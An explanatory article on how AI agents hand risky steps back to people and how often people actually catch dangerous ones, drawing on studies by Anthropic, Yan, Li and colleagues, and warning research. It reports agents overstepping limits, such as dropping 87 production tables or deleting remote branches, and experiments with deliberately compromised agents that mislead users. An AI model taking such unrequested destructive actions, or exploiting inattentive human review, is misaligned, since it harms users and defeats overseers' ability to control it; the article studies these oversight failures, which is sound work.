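# When AI agents hand risky steps back to people, does anyone check them?

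## What does it mean for an agent to hand a step back, and what is that supposed to achieve?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions for its user, such as running commands, editing files, filling in web forms, sending messages or spending money. Many agents stop before some of these actions and hand the step back to a person, who either approves it or performs it. Companies that sell agents present this pause as a safeguard, reasoning that the person will catch the model's mistakes. That can happen only if the person checks the step and can tell whether it is wrong.

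Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to reorganise a database, and partway through the agent concludes that an old table must be deleted. The agent can run the delete command itself, show the developer the command and run it after they approve, or print the command for the developer to paste into a terminal. In all three cases the command is the same, and if nobody objects, the table is deleted.

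*Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, an article by the database software maker Prisma, links to an incident in which a request about one field ended with 87 dropped tables. The project's settings pointed at the live production database, and nothing in the tool checked for that. This is an example of overreach, an agent action that goes beyond what the user asked for. Prisma's software now blocks its reset command when a coding agent tries to force it through. According to Prisma, the agent must then explain what it is attempting, warn that the action destroys all data, confirm whether the database is for development or production, and get the user's explicit consent. The agent then sets a variable that records the consent and reruns the command itself, so the safeguard relies on the agent it is meant to restrain for proof that the user agreed.

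### From a yes to taking the keyboard

Prisma's procedure is an elaborate approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action that the agent carries out itself if allowed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a simpler one. The example in Anthropic's documentation shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`), and four answers. The developer can say yes, say yes and stop further questions about commands of that form, say yes and switch to a mode with fewer prompts, or say no. The "don't ask again" answer creates an allow rule, a standing setting that lets a class of actions run without a prompt. For shell commands, Claude Code keeps the rule for future sessions in the same project. If the developer refuses and gives a reason, the agent continues, taking the reason into account. A "no" without a reason usually ends the agent's turn.

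As of late 2026, these prompts are part of what Anthropic calls Manual mode, which is no longer the usual starting point. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, new interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode by default. In that mode, a second model judges each proposed action before it runs, and its review replaces the person's for most risky actions.

Other makers still require a person's approval before the agent acts. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, asks for approval before every shell command by default, according to Google's *Execute shell commands*. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells an agent that investigates faults in cloud systems. The agent proposes the exact operation, its target and the steps for undoing the change, and runs nothing until an operator approves.

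That AWS agent had no permission to change anything until an update on August 25, 2026, according to Takayama (2026) in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. Before then, an operator who agreed with its plan had to carry it out. This is called a user-executed step, which the agent proposes and the person performs.

In Claude Code, a developer can run a handed-back command by typing an exclamation mark followed by the command. It runs directly, without Claude interpreting or approving it, and the output goes back into the conversation, where the agent responds to it. An agent that has printed a deletion command can therefore carry on as soon as the developer has pasted it in. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, commands entered this way run outside the sandbox, which limits what the agent's own commands can reach, even when the developer has turned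 sandboxing on. The exception is one strict setting. The same command can therefore face fewer technical restraints when a person runs it than when the agent does.

In web browser agents, the user-executed step takes the form of a takeover. The agent stops, and the person takes control, types a password or presses the payment button, and then hands control back. Google's browsing agent, Gemini in Chrome, uses both takeovers and approval prompts. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says that the agent may ask the user to take over to finalise a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account. The agent aims to ask only for confirmation when sending a message, submitting a form or modifying the user's data.

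OpenAI hands back different steps. Its cloud browser, which ChatGPT operates on a remote computer, pauses at a login page so that the user can enter the credentials. For a payment or a booking, however, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT asks the user to confirm in the chat and then takes the action, though the user may have to complete the last step on some websites. The user can therefore have to press the purchase button in one product but only approve the same purchase in another.

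An agent can also let the person edit a step before it runs, which is a middle option between asking for approval and having the person take over. AWS offers this to developers who build their own agents, under the name "return of control". AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for three days off. With simple confirmation, the employee sees the request and clicks Confirm or Reject. With return of control, the employee gets a form with the dates filled in, notices that the leave starts on a Sunday, corrects it and submits, and the application, not the agent, files the request. An edit can also invalidate a check that the agent has already made. In this example, the agent has compared three days with a balance of five. If the employee changes the three to a hundred, that comparison no longer covers the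 request, and the application has to catch the error.

These forms serve different purposes. Anthropic's prompts are meant to keep an agent from doing damage. AWS wants users to correct misunderstandings, and also mentions trust and compliance with regulations. The browser takeover began largely as a privacy measure. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* presented it as the way to enter login credentials and payment information. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the system in the later agent mode, since withdrawn, took no screenshots while the user was in control. A takeover can keep a password from the model and still fail as a check, for example if the user types the password into a fake bank page run by a thief. OpenAI evidently sees this problem, since a separate model now examines each sign-in request for signs of phishing before the user sees it.

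### Which part of the task comes back

When an agent hands a step back, the person usually receives little of the task, as a scheme from the study of cockpits, control rooms and other automated workplaces helps to show. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a machine may do all of the analysis and none of the implementing, or the reverse.

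The database case divides up as follows.

| Stage | In the database case | With an approval prompt | With a user-executed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reading the table definitions and the code | Agent | Agent |
| Analysing it | Concluding that nothing uses the old table | Agent | Agent |
| Selecting an action | Choosing to delete the table, with this command | Agent; the person can veto | Agent; the person can decline |
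| Implementing it | Running the command | Agent, after a yes | Person |

The user-executed step hands back only the last stage, implementing the action. The approval prompt hands back even less, since the person gets a veto but the agent still does the implementing. In both cases the agent has already chosen the action, based on files the developer may not have opened and an analysis the developer did not do. If the agent made a mistake in those earlier stages, such as missing a monthly billing job that still uses the old table, running the command by hand won't expose it. The developer would have to repeat part of the gathering and analysis, which neither form requires. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. Here, a developer who used to work out what to do now reviews what the agent has worked out.

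*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system ultimately exercises. The same deletion command can destroy different things depending on the account and connection through which it runs. If the developer runs it instead of the agent, it runs with the developer's permissions, which may well be wider than the agent's.

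Some designs hand back more than approval. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, which the developer can edit before any source code changes. The developer therefore helps choose what the agent will do. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* presents three settings for the company's Azure cloud management agent as steps of increasing trust. In the read-only setting, the agent only monitors, so people choose and carry out any action. In the review setting, the agent proposes actions and a person approves them. In the autonomous setting, the agent acts without approval. Microsoft tells customers to start with the review setting, however, which is the familiar arrangement.

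### What would make it oversight

Handing a step back to a person works as oversight only if they look at it, have the information needed to judge it, can recognise an error, and are free to refuse.

The easiest thing to take for granted is that the person reads the prompt. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its prompts, which might mean that they have stopped reading or that the agent mostly proposes sensible things. The first possibility is called habituation, in which people pay less attention to a signal that keeps repeating without consequence. A developer who has approved forty harmless commands in a morning may approve the next one without reading it.

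How well a person can judge a step depends on what they can find out as well as what the screen shows. The text of a deletion command does not show whether the connection leads to a test copy or to production, or whether a backup exists. The agent can add an explanation, but the explanation comes from the same agent that may have made the mistake. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company hides the agent's prose and its descriptions of commands from the automated reviewer so that the agent cannot argue the reviewer into a bad decision, whereas the human reviewer gets a description along with the command.

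For oversight, verifying a proposed step means checking it against evidence other than the agent's own word, closely enough to reveal an error. Looking up when a program last read from the table counts as verification, but rereading the agent's summary does not. Some products make verification easier. For example, a Google Cloud assistant answers questions about a customer's systems and provides an equivalent query that the customer can run to verify the result. The assistant also wrote the query, so the customer still has to check that it matches the question.

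Whether someone can recognise an error depends a good deal on the task. OpenAI has advised users of its cloud browser to check the website, recipient, date, price and proposed action before they confirm. Someone booking a restaurant table for Friday can do that because they know what the booking should look like. Someone who uses a coding agent because they do not know databases is less able to spot an error, however carefully they read. They may fall into automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Acting on a wrong recommendation is called a commission error. Examples include approving the deletion of a database table that is still in use and pasting in the command that deletes it.

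Every approval prompt has some version of "no", but the user may still not be free to refuse. In Gemini CLI, choosing Deny stops the agent, which is hardly practical for a user who has a deadline and no other way to finish the job.

Researchers can measure how well handing steps back works by the detection rate, the share of dangerous or wrong steps that the reviewer stops. The share of prompts that people approve is a poor substitute. If one step in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of steps and a reviewer who never reads them approves 100%, but the first has a detection rate of 100% and the second has a rate of zero. Researchers also need to measure the false rejection rate, which is how often the reviewer refuses steps that were safe and wanted, because a reviewer who refuses everything also has a detection rate of 100%.

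### Compared with what?

Even a known detection rate does not settle whether handing the step back is a good idea. Suppose that developers stop half of the dangerous commands an agent proposes. That is a large gain if the alternative is no check at all, as in a bypass mode, a setting that turns approval prompts off. (Anthropic tells users to reserve its own for isolated environments where the agent cannot cause damage, and there a prompt would have little to protect.)

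An agent that refuses the step stops every dangerous command but also every wanted one, so the same developers do worse than that agent on safety and better on usefulness. OpenAI's cloud browser at first worked much like this. According to the July 2026 version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the task stopped if a website required a login or a payment. By November the product used sign-in forms and confirmations instead, which were more convenient for users but required them to do the checking. A refusal also doesn't always prevent the harm, because the user may go on to do the same thing by hand.

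The comparison with an automated reviewer is the hardest to judge, and it is now the relevant one for Claude Code. Anthropic admits that the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode misses some dangerous actions, and says that whether the miss rate is acceptable depends on what the user did before. The reviewer is a substantial improvement for someone who had switched off all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checked every action before approving it. Anthropic warns against using auto mode in place of human review on sensitive operations. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. A user who wants to run a blocked step can also leave auto mode and answer the ordinary prompt. The person therefore sees fewer requests, but some are for actions that a model has already judged too dangerous to run.

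## How often do people stop a dangerous action when asked to approve it?

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its approval prompts. By August the share was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic interprets the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, and notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

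That reading may well be right, but a high approval rate can't establish it when most requests are safe, as OpenAI's experience with an automated reviewer shows. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that judges requests by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to act outside its sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 720 went to this reviewer, and it approved 713, or 99%, a larger share than Claude Code's users approve. Yet the same reviewer refused 90.3% of a set of artificial test cases in which the agent overreached.

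The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have grown more careless between March and August. But Claude may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or the mix of commands that trigger a prompt may have changed, and either would raise the figure even if people behaved the same way. The contrast with plans is somewhat better evidence of inattention, but a developer may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which is rarely a reason to reject a request to run the tests.

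Asking people how they decide tells us only a little about how often they stop a dangerous action. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study based on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, reports that how closely they monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, time, and fatigue. On this account, an approval could reflect any of these factors. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, little is known about whether people who review an agent's code closely look as closely at the actions it asks to perform.

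To get a detection rate, somebody has to put a known bad step in front of people and count how many refuse it.

### One dangerous command in a long session

In August 2026, Anthropic published a controlled test it had run on a coding agent's approval prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The replacement changed only the text on the screen, so nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved the command.

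The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
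| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The right-hand column of counts matters because many products use a person to back up a model. The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the model reviewer missed (about 5%), and about 15% of the 937 that it caught. So they did worse on the commands where the model needed help, and requiring approval from both would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943. Six cases are too few to conclude much from, but they don't suggest that people and models miss different things.

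Testers also became less likely to block dangerous commands as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Claude Code's ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts, including harmless ones. The comparison is rough because the people and setting differ, but testers late in a session seem to have been hardly more likely to refuse a clearly dangerous command than ordinary users are to refuse a command of any kind.

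The 13.6% figure may not carry over to real work, most obviously because the testers were not working on their own projects. A bad command could not delete their files or leak their passwords. A developer connected to a production database might read more carefully.

Other features of the experiment probably made the command easier to catch than it would be in practice. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. The organisers had also chosen clearly dangerous commands, whereas real overreach often looks like part of the task. In one internal incident that Anthropic recorded, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete the remote copies too. In another, a user told an agent to cancel a job, and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name. A user who had asked for a clean-up would have some reason to think a deletion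 command was correct.

Because each tester saw only one planted command, the experiment also can't show whether one tester in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none, or whether everyone reads about one prompt in seven. An employer could fix the first problem by choosing its reviewers well, but not the second.

A more serious gap is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. Some of the 143 refusals may have come from people who refused many commands, including safe ones. In a separate, earlier test, the automated reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. In the same round of testing, it caught 83% of 52 real cases of overreach, not far from its 89% in the tester experiment.

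Anthropic, which ran the study, also makes the product. It published the result in the announcement that auto mode would become the default, where a low score for people was convenient. The announcement is also slightly inconsistent about who the testers were. Its text calls them professional testers, but its chart caption, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* on his software blog, calls them paid developers. Willison found the result easy to believe because he already thought that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would not produce safe behaviour. He also noted that the automated reviewer would have let 11% of the commands through.

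None of these problems looks large enough to turn 13.6% into a good detection rate. With more than a thousand testers, chance would move the figure by only about two percentage points in either direction. Even if the testers had been three times as likely to refuse when working on their own code, they would still have approved more than half of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the harmful action. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. The share for auto mode was 2.4%. This suggests that people fail to stop some dangerous actions outside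 the laboratory, but it doesn't provide a detection rate, because nobody counted the dangerous actions that people refused. The two modes are also hard to compare, because users chose their own mode and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

### When a third or more of the steps are bad

People stop far more bad steps when such steps are common. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied everyday assistants instead of coding agents. The 113 participants, all living in the United States and none working in the software industry, supervised an assistant through one simulated day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were required by the day's stated goals and 7 were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had requested.

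Yan compared three permission designs. In one, 34 people approved or refused each action. In another, a model let 8 harmless actions through and sent the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, to the 44 people in that group. The remaining 35 people first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Most chose "ask", so they were still prompted about most of the overreach.

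The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when a prompt put it in front of them.

| Overreach action | Prompt for every action | Model filters first | User sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
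| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who saw every action therefore stopped about 60% of the overreach, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. They still let 94.1% of the required actions go ahead, so they were distinguishing good steps from bad ones, even though they had no software background.

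Some approvals were probably not failures to notice a problem. Nearly everyone approved the airport call, presumably because confirming a flight has no downside and might help. Yan reasonably counts the call as overreach because the task did not require it, but a user who approves a helpful extra has not obviously missed anything. Without the airport call, the approval rate among people who saw every action falls from 40% to 32%.

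Other approvals are harder to explain as personal preference. Before the simulated day began, participants looked at some of the same actions and said whether the assistant should take them automatically, ask first or never take them. In the group that set rules, 56 of the overreach prompts concerned an action that the same person had put under "never" a few minutes earlier, and participants approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the action in context.

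The rules group had a high approval rate, 66.8%, but Yan treats that comparison as exploratory because these participants saw a prompt only where their own rule was "ask". Someone who felt strongly about private messages could set "never" and drop out of the count, leaving more permissive people behind. This can't fully explain the high rate, though. Even if every overreach action that a rule settled without a prompt is counted as a refusal, the most favourable assumption possible, the group still approved 133 of 245, or 54%, against 40% for those who saw every action.

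The comparison of total protection does not have this problem, because it covers all the overreach, whether a person or a rule decided it. The rules group blocked about 20 percentage points less of it than the group with a prompt for every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). After the random assignment, Yan recruited some extra people for the rules group alone, but leaving them out makes the gap slightly larger. The study does not show why the people who wrote rules went on to approve more. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

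A browser game provides a test with developers' commands, a similar share of bad steps and a great many more decisions. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, a post on a software blog, presented it as a one-minute test of how well players could tell dangerous commands from benign ones under time pressure. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* later gave the results for more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players missed about 34% of the threats. (That the two figures match is a coincidence.)

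Players missed some kinds of dangerous command far more often than others. They missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as an order to delete everything on the disk, 23.8% of those that made a lasting change to the system's settings, 33.4% of those that sent data out or ran untrusted code, and 35.0% of those that read files outside the project, such as stored login credentials. They did worst on `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of players approved. It runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze", so players couldn't tell from the command alone what it would do. The game displayed the suspicious script just above the prompt, but most players evidently didn't read it or didn't understand it.

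The players also blocked many safe commands, enough that an agent would not get much done. They blocked the deletion of old build output, a routine chore, 45% of the time, and a harmless change to the project's package source 59% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only about 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

The post describes itself as a report on a game, not an academic study, and its detection rate is best read as a game result. Some of the players came from a link on a programmers' forum, they had only a score at stake, and they were timed. The comparisons between types of command are probably more reliable than the overall rate, since players were timed in the same way for all of them.

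### Noticing a compromised agent without a prompt

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens without an approval prompt. The researchers built a test platform called HAT-Lab, in which people used agents for realistic tasks such as choosing a job candidate, planning a trip or preparing a medical report. They had compromised the agents beforehand so that each would mislead or harm its user. Each of the 303 participants did three of nine tasks. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants neutrally whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

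With the weakest warning, a single notice at the start, only 8.6% of participants answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether they had noticed anything odd. A reminder beside each of the agent's responses raised this to 20.0%. An alert that halted the work when the output looked suspicious, and that participants had to acknowledge, raised it to 25.0%.

The 8.6% is easy to confuse with the paper's 2.7%, the share of people in the weakest-warning condition who sensed that something was wrong and could also describe the attack correctly. With the alert, that share was 17.2%. The figures for everyone who sensed that something was wrong, including the 8.6%, are more relevant to oversight because a person who has a bad feeling about a payment can refuse it without knowing how the attack works.

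It is unclear whether the percentages are shares of people or of tasks. Li and colleagues describe 8.6% as a share of participants, but elsewhere they count 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack. The 8.6% is probably a share of tasks, and the share of people is higher because someone who did three tasks had three chances to notice. The uncertainty matters less here because a rate per task is easier to compare with a rate per prompt. But it would be wrong to conclude from the 8.6% that more than nine in ten people never noticed anything.

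Seeing a task as serious did not help participants much either. They rated the medical task the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it.

### Why the rates differ so much

Depending on the study, people caught anything from under a tenth of the bad steps to about two thirds.

| Study | Share of steps that were bad | Did people expect trouble? | What counted as a catch | Detection rate |
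|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, weakest warning | One attack in every task | One notice at the start | Saying afterwards that something seemed odd | 8.6% |
| Anthropic | One command in a session | No | Refusing the command | 13.6% |
| Yan, prompt for every action | 7 of 18 | Not told, but had answered questions about permissions | Refusing an action outside the task | About 60% |
| scalex.dev | About a third | Yes | Refusing the command within the time limit | About 66% |

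Part of the difference comes from how often people saw commands they should refuse. In the browser game, a player who approved everything would make a mistake on about one command in three, and the game froze for a couple of seconds after each mistake, so players quickly learned that they were expected to refuse some commands. One of Anthropic's testers could approve fifty commands in a row without seeing one that should be refused.

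However, the share of bad steps can't fully explain how often people stop them. Every task in HAT-Lab contained an attack, and people noticed hardly any of them. In Yan's study, overreach made up 7 of the 10 prompts for people whose agent had a model filtering its actions, compared with 7 of 18 for people who saw everything. The first group approved slightly more of the overreach, although the higher share should have made it easier to be suspicious. A high share of bad steps seems to help only people who know about it or find out as they go. The players of the game knew before they started. Yan's participants had at least spent a few minutes answering questions about what an assistant should and shouldn't do alone, which may have made them more wary.

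The studies differed just as much in what they showed people. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount, the recipient or the data involved, and participants knew the day's goals, so they could catch the lounge pass by comparing a sentence with a short list. A developer who sees a command has to work out what it will do, and the command alone may not show that. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, attributes 31 of them in part to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. One of its examples is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but can run any code the script contains. The command people missed most often in the browser game was of the same kind. In HAT-Lab, people mostly saw a finished, plausible answer and would have had to check the agent's sources to find the fault.

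The task and the display seem to have mattered more than technical skill. Yan's participants, none of whom worked in software, did far better than the testers in a coding study, but judging a lounge pass is easier than judging a shell command. In HAT-Lab, people with advanced technical expertise noticed less often than everyone else, but the difference was small (6.8% against 9.6% with the weakest warning). Neither comparison shows that expertise is useless.

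Finally, the studies count different things. Anthropic counted any refusal of a plainly dangerous command, whatever the reason. Yan counted refusals of actions that went beyond the request. A reasonable user might welcome some of those actions, so the 60% understates how often people stopped things they didn't want. The HAT-Lab figure includes people who were only unsure, and some of them might have gone ahead if there had been a button to press.

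Anthropic's experiment is the closest to real use of a coding agent with ordinary prompts, because it put one bad request in a long run of harmless ones without warning. If anything, real sessions contain fewer bad actions. In the OpenAI snapshot, the automated reviewer refused 7 actions out of 10,000, so a user could work for days without meeting one. For everyday assistants, the only evidence is Yan's study. Its examples of overreach are realistic, such as making small purchases and looking through the user's messages, but few customers would keep using an assistant that overstepped seven times in a day. The 60% is probably higher than the same people would manage after months with an assistant whose requests were nearly always sensible.

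## Why does attention to prompts fade?

Anthropic's testers became less likely to stop a dangerous command as their sessions went on, and there are several possible explanations. The testers may have become habituated, so that the prompts no longer caught their attention. They may have kept reading but stopped expecting a bad command because they had seen only harmless ones. Or they may have decided that reading was a waste of time. All three would lead testers to approve the command, but they call for different remedies. A break may help someone who is habituated, but it does little for someone who thinks reading is a waste of time.

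### Getting used to the prompt

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested whether people notice when a familiar dialog box changes. They paid online workers to answer the same box as many times as they could in five minutes. For the first two and a half minutes, workers could only answer "yes", and a line of text in the box counted the boxes so far. Then the researchers replaced the count with an instruction to press "no" to finish the study early. Workers who did so got the same pay for less work. Yet only 14% of those with an ordinary dialog pressed "no" the first time the instruction appeared. About 60% never pressed it, although the box kept coming back and the researchers eventually put the instruction in capital letters.

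Attention faded without much repetition. Another group got the instruction after only 22 boxes, and 13% of them responded at once, about the same share as among people who had clicked through many more.

The experiment encouraged people to stop reading, since the researchers had asked for speed and the text was useless until it changed. It also had no group that saw only a few boxes, so it could not show how much of the inattention came from repetition. A year later, in *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues varied the number of repetitions. With an ordinary dialog, people who had seen many repetitions were about a third as likely to respond to the change as people who had seen few.

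These experiments lasted minutes, but Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people for longer in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). They explain habituation as a kind of learning. When a signal first appears, the brain forms a model of it and compares later signals with that model. If they match, the response weakens. This happens automatically, so a person can stop paying attention without deciding to.

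In one experiment, researchers scanned people's brains and tracked their eye movements as they viewed security warnings on each day of a working week. Attention fell over the week, despite partly recovering between days. If the same holds for approval prompts, a developer who spends Monday clicking through them will start Tuesday more attentive than at the end of Monday, but less attentive than on Monday morning.

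The other experiment followed people for three weeks of ordinary life, during which they saw privacy warnings as they installed apps on their phones. They heeded the warnings much less by the end. The decline was much smaller in a group whose warnings kept changing in appearance, for example by turning red or jiggling. These changes gave no new information about an app's risk, so they should have made little difference to people who had simply judged the warnings not worth reading. This is fairly good evidence that habituation caused at least part of the decline.

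Vance and colleagues criticise earlier laboratory studies for showing people far more warnings in a short session than they would normally see. That objection is fair for browser warnings, which most people rarely encounter, but less so for coding agents, which can easily produce fifty prompts in an afternoon.

People may also be habituated before an agent shows them its first prompt. In a laboratory study that Vance and colleagues summarise, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those said afterwards that they had ignored it because they saw warnings every day. In another experiment in *Your Attention Please*, online workers who thought they were reviewing games met a dialog asking to install software. The dialog named the publisher as Microsoft for some workers and "Miicr0s0ft" for others, and gave no other clue to the impostor. With an ordinary dialog, 64 of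 101 people (63%) installed the software from Microsoft and 53 of 87 (61%) installed it from the impostor. Of those 53, 44 could not pick out the impostor's name from a list afterwards. The workers saw the dialog only once in the study, but most had presumably clicked through many like it on their own computers.

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied a more routine kind of request. At the time, just before a user installed an app, Android phones listed everything it would be able to do, such as read messages or find the phone's location. In a survey of 308 Android users, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of 24 people the researchers watched install an app, four looked at the list, ten knew about it but did not look, and ten did not know it existed.

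Three of the ten who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. One participant had worried about apps that could track the phone's location, but stopped worrying because so many apps asked for it. These are plausible cases of habituation, though the participants may also have concluded that the requests were normal. Fading attention does not explain the ten who had never noticed the list.

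### Looking for something that is almost never there

A person can read every prompt and still become worse at catching bad ones. Researchers who study visual search describe a prevalence effect, in which people looking for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They tend to stop searching sooner, and they need stronger evidence before they say they have found something.

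Some of that caution makes sense. Suppose a reviewer feels uneasy about 90% of dangerous commands and 5% of harmless ones. If a third of the commands are dangerous, as in the browser game described earlier, 1,000 commands will produce about 300 justified alarms and 33 false ones. The reviewer should trust the feeling, which is right nine times out of ten. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the same reviewer will have about 50 false alarms for each justified one. After a few dozen false alarms, most people would start to approve commands that made them slightly uneasy. Their detection rate would fall because they would need more evidence before refusing, even though they could still tell dangerous commands from harmless ones as well as before.

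This could explain part of the gap between the game's players and Anthropic's testers. In Yan's experiment with everyday assistants, a higher share of bad requests did not help people stop them. But the participants had little chance to learn how common bad requests were, because each made only a few decisions and nobody told them about their mistakes.

Rarity is also hard to separate from habituation, because a run of harmless prompts produces both. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester has seen the same kind of box many times and has also gathered evidence that the agent behaves well. The workers in *Your Attention Please* similarly saw a long run of identical boxes before a single important change. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to find out whether people who approve a bad step have read it.

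Sabri's *Stop Pressing 1*, a poster for the DEF CON security conference, proposes a method that could help. Before approving an action, the operator types a prediction of what the agent is about to do, and the researcher compares it with what the agent does. An operator who cannot say that a command will delete a folder either did not read it or did not understand it, while one who predicts the deletion and still approves it has made a different mistake. Writing a prediction would itself make people read more closely, so Sabri also plans to test ordinary confirmation prompts for comparison.

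### When skipping the prompt makes sense

People might also stop reading prompts because reading them isn't worth the effort. Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, has argued that people who reject security advice are often behaving rationally, because the effort of following it outweighs the harm it prevents. Whether this is true of approval prompts depends on how long a prompt takes to read, how often it matters and how much damage a bad step does.

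Reading every prompt carefully can take more time than it saves. As an invented example, suppose a developer's time is worth $60 an hour, a prompt takes ten seconds to read properly, one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and careful reading catches half of the dangerous ones. The developer then has to read about 2,000 prompts to prevent one bad action, which takes about five and a half hours and costs about $330. If the typical bad action deletes a file that takes half an hour to restore, reading every prompt is a poor use of time. A developer who works in a sandbox with good backups may well be in this position.

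Reading a prompt helps even less if the person doesn't understand it. When Felt and colleagues asked Android users what three of the permissions meant, only 8 of 302 got all three right. But understanding a warning doesn't guarantee that people will act on it. *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, notes that even experts dismiss warnings they understand, because they find them unimportant. In pilot work for the "Miicr0s0ft" experiment, people who noticed the misspelled name but installed the software anyway often said their antivirus program made them feel safe.

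If people do weigh warnings this way, they should pay more attention to the ones that are usually right. Data from web browsers fit that prediction fairly well. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how often Firefox and Chrome users clicked through security warnings, based on more than 25 million warnings shown during ordinary browsing.

| Type of warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
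|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most people heeded the warning. The malicious-software and fake-site warnings were almost always correct, and people obeyed them at least three quarters of the time. The identity warnings were much less reliable, because a browser often can't distinguish an attack from a badly set up website. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier research in which 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites set off a false identity warning, and they accept that clicking through such warnings may be safe and rational. They worry that people who often see false warnings may learn to click through the real ones too.

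The table does not prove that reliability made the difference, since the warnings also differed in appearance and in the harm they described. The gap between the browsers on identity warnings is especially hard to interpret because Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. One person's nine visits to a badly configured site could therefore count as one click-through in Firefox and nine in Chrome.

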